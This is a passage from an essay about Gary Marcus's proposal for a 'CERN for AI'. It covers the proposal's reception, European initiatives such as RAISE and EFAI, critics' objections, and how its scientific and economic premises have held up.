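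His scientific views explain why he could move between these aims so easily. In December 2025 he said of large language models that "you can't really align them", meaning nobody can make them reliably follow human intentions. According to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he attributed this to gaps in their knowledge. If that is right, safety also requires the top-down knowledge he wanted in 2017, and one laboratory could work on both aims. Someone who thinks researchers can make language models safe would give a safety laboratory quite different work.

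Marcus has continued to call for regulation. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), a post from 3 September, he opposed a permanent ban by the United States alone, but he still wanted an AI agency and thought a temporary pause might be necessary. He appeared in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) at the end of that month, on the day that technology executives met President Trump.

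Marcus most recently restated the proposal in July 2026, just after the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. The model was roughly as good as the best American ones, and anyone with enough hardware would be able to download it and run it for free. In *China has all but caught up*, Marcus considered seven possible American responses and preferred the last, which was to stop trying to win a race and make AI "a global public good", with an international effort in medicine and science. He quoted his 2017 article at length, though he misdated the Geneva talk to 2016. He thought a recent speech by Xi Jinping might provide an opening, but was unsure how far to trust it.

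So the purpose was again close to that of 2017, and safety played little part in it. But Marcus's argument about ownership had changed. In Geneva he had feared that a few companies would own AI, whereas he now argued that no company had a lasting technical advantage and that price wars would leave little profit. His reasons for public ownership were now that the rivalry with China was futile and that companies had built AI largely on the public's work without paying for it.

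He also proposed to "outlaw closed source AI", meaning that developers would have to share their models and training data with accredited scientists and research organisations. This would give outside researchers the access he had asked the Senate for. Elsewhere in the post, he went much further and said he wanted AI in the public domain. That is hard to reconcile with the safety reviews he had called for in 2023, because regulators cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

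Another of the seven options looked more like CERN. The government would buy OpenAI and Anthropic cheaply and turn them into national laboratories, where accredited scientists would compete for access, as physicists do for time on an accelerator. Marcus saw "poetic justice" in this but worried that the government would use the data for mass surveillance. His preferred option avoided that danger by relying on a disclosure law and a deal with China, neither of which would involve employing scientists. The international effort in medicine and science would still need an institution to run it, and he again gave no budget, site or list of members.

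## Who took up the idea, who rejected it, and how its premises have fared

Marcus later recalled that his proposal had met little response, but a few people did answer it. Anthony Picciano, an education scholar at the City University of New York, responded almost at once in a blog post, *Gary Marx*, which calls Marcus by that name throughout. Picciano liked Marcus's account of the problem but doubted his solution. He wrote that Google, Apple and Facebook would never give up their own interest in AI, and that competition would make them wary of working with each other. He expected at least one of these companies to make major breakthroughs within ten to fifteen years.

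Picciano's forecast was the bigger problem for Marcus, since a public laboratory could have gone ahead without the companies' cooperation. In the extract Picciano quoted, Marcus conceded that corporate labs had the resources for big questions, but he thought quarterly reports kept them on narrow problems, such as placing advertisements, that were "unlikely to lead to major breakthroughs". If companies were going to make the breakthroughs anyway, the remaining question was who would own them.

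Hill endorsed the proposal in 2018 but slightly misread it. Marcus had split machine reading into three problems: parsing sentences, connecting their content with other knowledge, and working out what a writer implies. He wrote that each was a lifetime's work for a university lab. Hill applied the phrase to all three together, which makes the task sound a third as large. Hill also described a consortium that would work closely with corporate labs, whereas Marcus wanted a counterweight to them. Philipp Slusallek, whom Hill quoted, hoped it would lead to commercial spin-offs.

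### Who thought of it first

Hill credited Marcus with the proposal, but most of the Europeans who later popularised the phrase "CERN for AI" did not. The research network CLAIRE has campaigned for one since 2018, meaning publicly owned computing infrastructure with research and early-stage development attached. Its campaign page describes the idea as a signature element of CLAIRE's own vision. Three of the 26 items on the page's reading list are by Marcus, and the two oldest items are ITU's summit report and his New York Times article. These dates are consistent with CLAIRE having got the idea from him, but the list runs to October 2023, so it can't show what the network's founders had read in 2018.

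The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) credits Marcus with the idea on a page advertising a debate where he was to speak, so it had some reason to overstate his role. It dates the idea to June 2017, but he had already made the comparison with CERN on stage there in November 2016. Nothing on CLAIRE's list is earlier, though the comparison is an obvious one and somebody else may have made it before him.

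Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI", according to Hoos and Irgens in *The European Commission is playing with words*. Marcus had published his proposal more than seven years earlier.

### The European version

Von der Leyen had made her proposal in July 2024, while seeking a second term. In her political guidelines for the European Commission, the European Union's executive, she promised a European AI Research Council, modeled on CERN, to "pool all of our resources". She gave the promise one sentence and did not mention Marcus in it.

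Others filled in the details. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a blueprint from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposed an institution to build general-purpose AI that people can trust. Some of its researchers would work in-house to protect sensitive results, while programme directors with wide discretion would fund outside teams. The members would at first be European countries and close research partners such as Britain and Canada. The blueprint's cost estimate is €30–35 billion over the first three years.

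CERN itself favoured a less centralised arrangement than Marcus did. *A European Strategy for AI in science* (2025), a joint response to a European Commission consultation by the intergovernmental laboratories CERN, EMBL, ESO and ILL, recommended a council to set the direction and a small number of centres of excellence, some of them inside existing organisations. The four laboratories stood to host those centres, so they had an interest in the recommendation. The response did not recommend a new organisation modelled on CERN, and it did not mention Marcus.

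The European Commission chose a still looser arrangement. Its *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) proposed the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), a "virtual institute" to coordinate computing power, data, researchers and grants. According to Science Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* (2025), the Commission intended RAISE to fulfil its promise of a CERN for AI. The core of RAISE was €107 million in research grants, less than half a per cent of what the think tank's blueprint would have cost. A Commission director said that RAISE would create no new physical institute and was about "connecting the dots" between existing scientists.

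University leaders welcomed RAISE but wanted more money. Nathan Benaich, an investor who co-writes an annual report on the AI industry, told Science Business that he had sat through three sessions on it and still had no idea what it was in concrete terms. Other critics complained that projects might not start until 2028 or 2029. Anna Kreshuk of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory pointed out that EU projects then running had been defined before ChatGPT came out and their researchers had little freedom to change course.

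If governments had accepted Marcus's proposal in 2017 and taken about as long to begin, work on machine reading would have started around 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3. The consortium would have had to choose between the programme its members had agreed to fund and the technique behind GPT-3, which was overtaking it. CERN can plan decades ahead partly because no other organisation is close to building a better collider.

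Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead the board of CAIRNE (formerly CLAIRE), rejected the Commission's use of CERN's name for RAISE. They argued that CERN succeeded because a treaty protects it, governments alone pay for it, and its funding lasts for decades. They also credited its single site, a governing body with both scientific and political delegates, and the visiting researchers who take what they learn home. They are right that RAISE is a poor match, because it has no treaty and no site, and it depends on the Commission's budget.

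But their goal also differs from Marcus's, because they want Europe to stop depending on American technology companies, whereas he wanted a technology open to everyone. A laboratory founded to make Europe independent has a reason to keep its best work from rivals. They did not mention Marcus, although they wrote that European scientists had been calling for a CERN for AI for nearly ten years.

RAISE grew slowly in 2026 and was still in its pilot phase at the end of August, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) reported that Nvidia, Google DeepMind, the French AI company Mistral and others pledged support in October. Such support can include computing time and access to advanced models. At the same time, CERN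 and Mistral agreed to develop a model trained on billions of simulated particle collisions, which could help physicists identify particles and notice unexpected signals. CERN has become a centre for one kind of AI research, working with a company and using deep learning, an approach in which Marcus thought new ideas were running out.

A separate plan came closer to a real laboratory. In November 2025 France, Germany and the European Commission announced a non-profit European Frontier AI Initiative ("frontier" means the most capable models of the day). Bertuzzi (2026), in *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*, reported that it was due to launch in late March. But in July the entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026), still described it as a way of coordinating research and investment.

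On 2 December 2026 the French presidency announced the European Future AI Lab (EFAI), which looks like the same project under a new name, in Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). The lab is a non-profit venture of seven countries. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that it would combine public computing time with €800 million in private commitments over five years. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, initial funding exceeds €1 billion and work should begin in the second quarter of 2027.

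EFAI is the closest thing to a CERN for AI that any group of governments has agreed to. It falls short of Hoos and Irgens's standards because much of its funding is private. The French government also presents it as "sovereign" research, which is not the global public good Marcus had in mind.

Europe's plan to buy large amounts of computing power has gone less well. The Commission wanted €20 billion for seven AI "gigafactories", data centres full of specialised chips. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in November that the plan had yet to take off because member states were fighting over the 2028–2034 budget. A worldwide consortium would find such a plan harder than these 27 countries do, since they already share a budget.

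### Objections and replies

Some people who fear catastrophic risks from AI think a CERN for AI is a distraction. In their view, the main obstacle to safety is a lack of political will and enforcement, which more research would not fix. They think governments would most likely found a laboratory that spent its time catching up with the leading companies and did little for safety. A joint project that replaced those companies might help more, but they see little chance of one. They would prefer a treaty that bans the most dangerous uses and kinds of AI, followed by an agency to verify compliance.

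Chatham House, the London think tank, raised a milder form of this worry, warning that technical fixes to models could distract from regulation and public accountability. It also replied that a research institute could complement regulators and treaties. That reply is weaker if ministers have time for only one big international negotiation on AI. The objection applies to the safety laboratory that Marcus proposed in 2023, the version for which Chatham House named him as an advocate. His 2017 plan was meant to make AI more capable, which a treaty would not have done.

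Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, favours a CERN for AI, but he wrote that the biggest obstacle was the lack of a detailed plan that dealt with people's natural doubts, above all about the incentives of companies and countries. He had earlier told a student at Berkeley that the idea was controversial because it went against some parties' interests, but later decided that this was the wrong answer. Proponents, he said, had not settled the project's basic goals, who would join, who would make decisions, or how members would sell what they invented. His criticism fits Marcus, who left almost all of these questions open.

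To give companies a reason to join, Brundage proposed that they first work together on chips and data centres that are hard to steal from, which each company wants but none can easily get from chipmakers on its own. They would pool their most valuable ideas only later. He also argued that a single project with a long lead could slow down for safety, whereas closely matched companies cannot. But the leading companies have the least reason to join, and an unfinished profit-sharing plan is unlikely to persuade them.

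Events in Europe suggest that Marcus's first answer was better than he thought. Petropoulos and his co-authors, with comments from Brundage among others, produced much of the detail Marcus had asked for, including a legal form, a governing structure and a cost. The Commission then launched RAISE at a tiny fraction of that cost. A detailed plan may be necessary, but governments also have to want the project enough to pay for it.

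Chatham House listed several other risks:

- **Cost and delay.** The Large Hadron Collider took over a decade and the work of more than 10,000 scientists and engineers. A computing centre should be quicker, because its owners can add chips in batches.
- **Distance from the leading companies.** Researchers at a public institute might understand the newest systems less well than colleagues inside the companies that build them. They would depend on those companies for information unless the law required disclosure.
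- **Capture by big firms.** CERN's council gives every member state one vote, which helps to stop any single country or interest from taking over.
- **Theft.** Testing a company's model properly may require a copy of it, and every copy is another chance for a leak.
- **Geopolitics.** Most leading laboratories are in the United States and China, and founding an international body may be harder now than it was after the Second World War.

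The reply about capture is the least convincing. Equal votes protect small countries from large ones, but they do little to protect an institute from the companies that supply its models and chips. RAISE already accepts such contributions. The Commission asks donors to show sustained support for science beyond their direct commercial interests, but losing a donor whose models its researchers use every day would be awkward.

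### Was deep learning stuck?

AI has since overcome several of the limits Marcus described in 2017. He complained then that no system could follow the instruction "Read this story and summarize what it means". Today anyone can give a chatbot that instruction and get a good summary in seconds. Current systems also write software and prove difficult theorems. They correctly answer questions based on the examples Marcus used against earlier systems, such as whether grape juice is safe to drink and whether clothes left at the dry cleaner's are still there.

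Deep learning's methods were incomplete in 2017, and it did need new ones to get this far. Petropoulos and colleagues described a shift in the mid-2020s from imitating human text towards reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever worked. Developers also began giving models more computing time for each answer. But the new methods still use neural networks, and engineers did not have to write down common sense by hand. The networks learned a great deal of what Marcus called top-down knowledge from text. That removes the strongest scientific reason for his consortium, which was to build a knowledge base that nobody would build alone.

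Marcus replied in his 2026 interview with Antithesis that the companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods, as in Claude Code. There is some truth in this, because a programming assistant that runs its code and reads the error messages uses ordinary software, with exact rules, to check a neural network's work. But a network still writes the program and decides what to try next, so this is a looser hybrid than the one he described in 2020.

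Some public funders also want to look beyond current methods. At the Copenhagen conference where the Commission launched RAISE, a Commission official said that a planned "moonshot" would pursue forms of AI beyond large language models, as Science Business reported. The early research priorities of Europe's frontier laboratory included "world models", according to MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*. These are internal models of how an environment behaves, and Marcus has long said that machines need them. But researchers usually train neural networks to learn such models from data, so the plans are not evidence that he was right about how to build them, and he is not credited in either plan.

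### Can machines read medicine?

Current language models can do the basic task Marcus set. They can identify whether a reported drug trial had a control group, even if the word "control" never appears, and compare the result with that of another trial. They can also explain why two studies that seem to disagree may not. Many scientists already use AI for something like this. In a 2025 Elsevier survey of more than 3,000 researchers, reported by Science Business, 58 per cent had used an AI tool for work, up from 37 per cent a year earlier. Respondents thought AI could save them time by finding and summarising the latest research.

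However, 39 per cent of them called AI unreliable and only 22 per cent called it trustworthy. The survey measured opinions, not mistakes, and the tools have improved since, but reliability matters more when a system combines many papers than when it summarises one. If a system has a 98 per cent chance of reading each trial correctly, and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 36 per cent chance of reading fifty trials without a mistake. Many of the mistakes would be harmless, and a second system could catch some of the others, but a doctor who relies on the combined result needs to know which ones remain.

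Marcus's present criticism is strongest on reliability. He now says less about what language models cannot do and more about whether anyone can depend on them. In December 2025, for example, he said that nobody could really align them. This criticism is compatible with rapid progress, since a system can become far more capable and still fail in ways that are hard to predict. It is also harder to refute than his 2017 claim, because no number of successes proves that a system is reliable enough for medicine.

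### Could companies not do the job?

Google, which makes most of its money from advertisements, produced a major scientific breakthrough useful in medicine, and Picciano's forecast came true early. AlphaFold, a deep-learning system from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Two million researchers use it, according to the European Commission.

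But AlphaFold also supports part of Marcus's case. The European Commission stressed that the project had needed high-quality experimental data from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, an intergovernmental body whose founders were inspired by CERN. Companies may train models well but leave the slow work of producing shared scientific data to public institutions. A consortium focused mainly on producing such data would have been less ambitious than the one Marcus wanted, but probably more useful.

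OpenAI fits Marcus's argument less well. In his 2017 article he called it "tiny by comparison" with CERN. It later released ChatGPT and, in January 2025, announced a $100 billion plan with two partners to build data centres in the United States. In Geneva, Marcus had imagined that big, open science projects would bring a breakthrough from about 2020. His timing was good, but companies owned most of the big projects.

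### Who owns AI now?

Marcus was right to worry about concentration, though patents have mattered less than he expected. Several companies, including Mistral and the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Moonshot, publish open-weight models. They release the numbers a network has learned, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and adapt the models. No single company can therefore own AI in the way Marcus feared Google might.

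Computing power is much more concentrated. The European Commission put the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the European Union's at less than 5 per cent. A university can download an open-weight model but could not have trained it, and has no say in whether the company that trained it will publish the next one. Open weights have given the public access to a good deal of AI but no control over what companies build.

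### Does AI need no giant machine?

Stuart Russell had argued in Geneva that AI needed no equivalent of CERN's collider, which he said cost $65 billion. Marcus disputed that figure as far too high. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, Microsoft's chief executive said in January 2025 that the company would spend $80 billion on infrastructure that year, which is more than even Russell's figure for the collider.

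The cost of developing a leading model is still rising. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* puts the growth at a factor of 3.5 every year, which would multiply the cost by more than forty in three years. It cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets would be able to train such models. EFAI's private backers have promised an average of €160 million a year. Public computing time will add to that, but the laboratory will have to find cheaper methods or concentrate on problems that the largest companies neglect.

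The best argument for a CERN for AI today is that AI research at the highest level now needs equipment that universities and most countries cannot buy alone. Neither man made this argument in 2017. The comparison with a collider is still imperfect, because companies have bought the machines themselves and a data centre is easy to divide. Governments can help AI researchers by renting chips for them to use wherever they already work.
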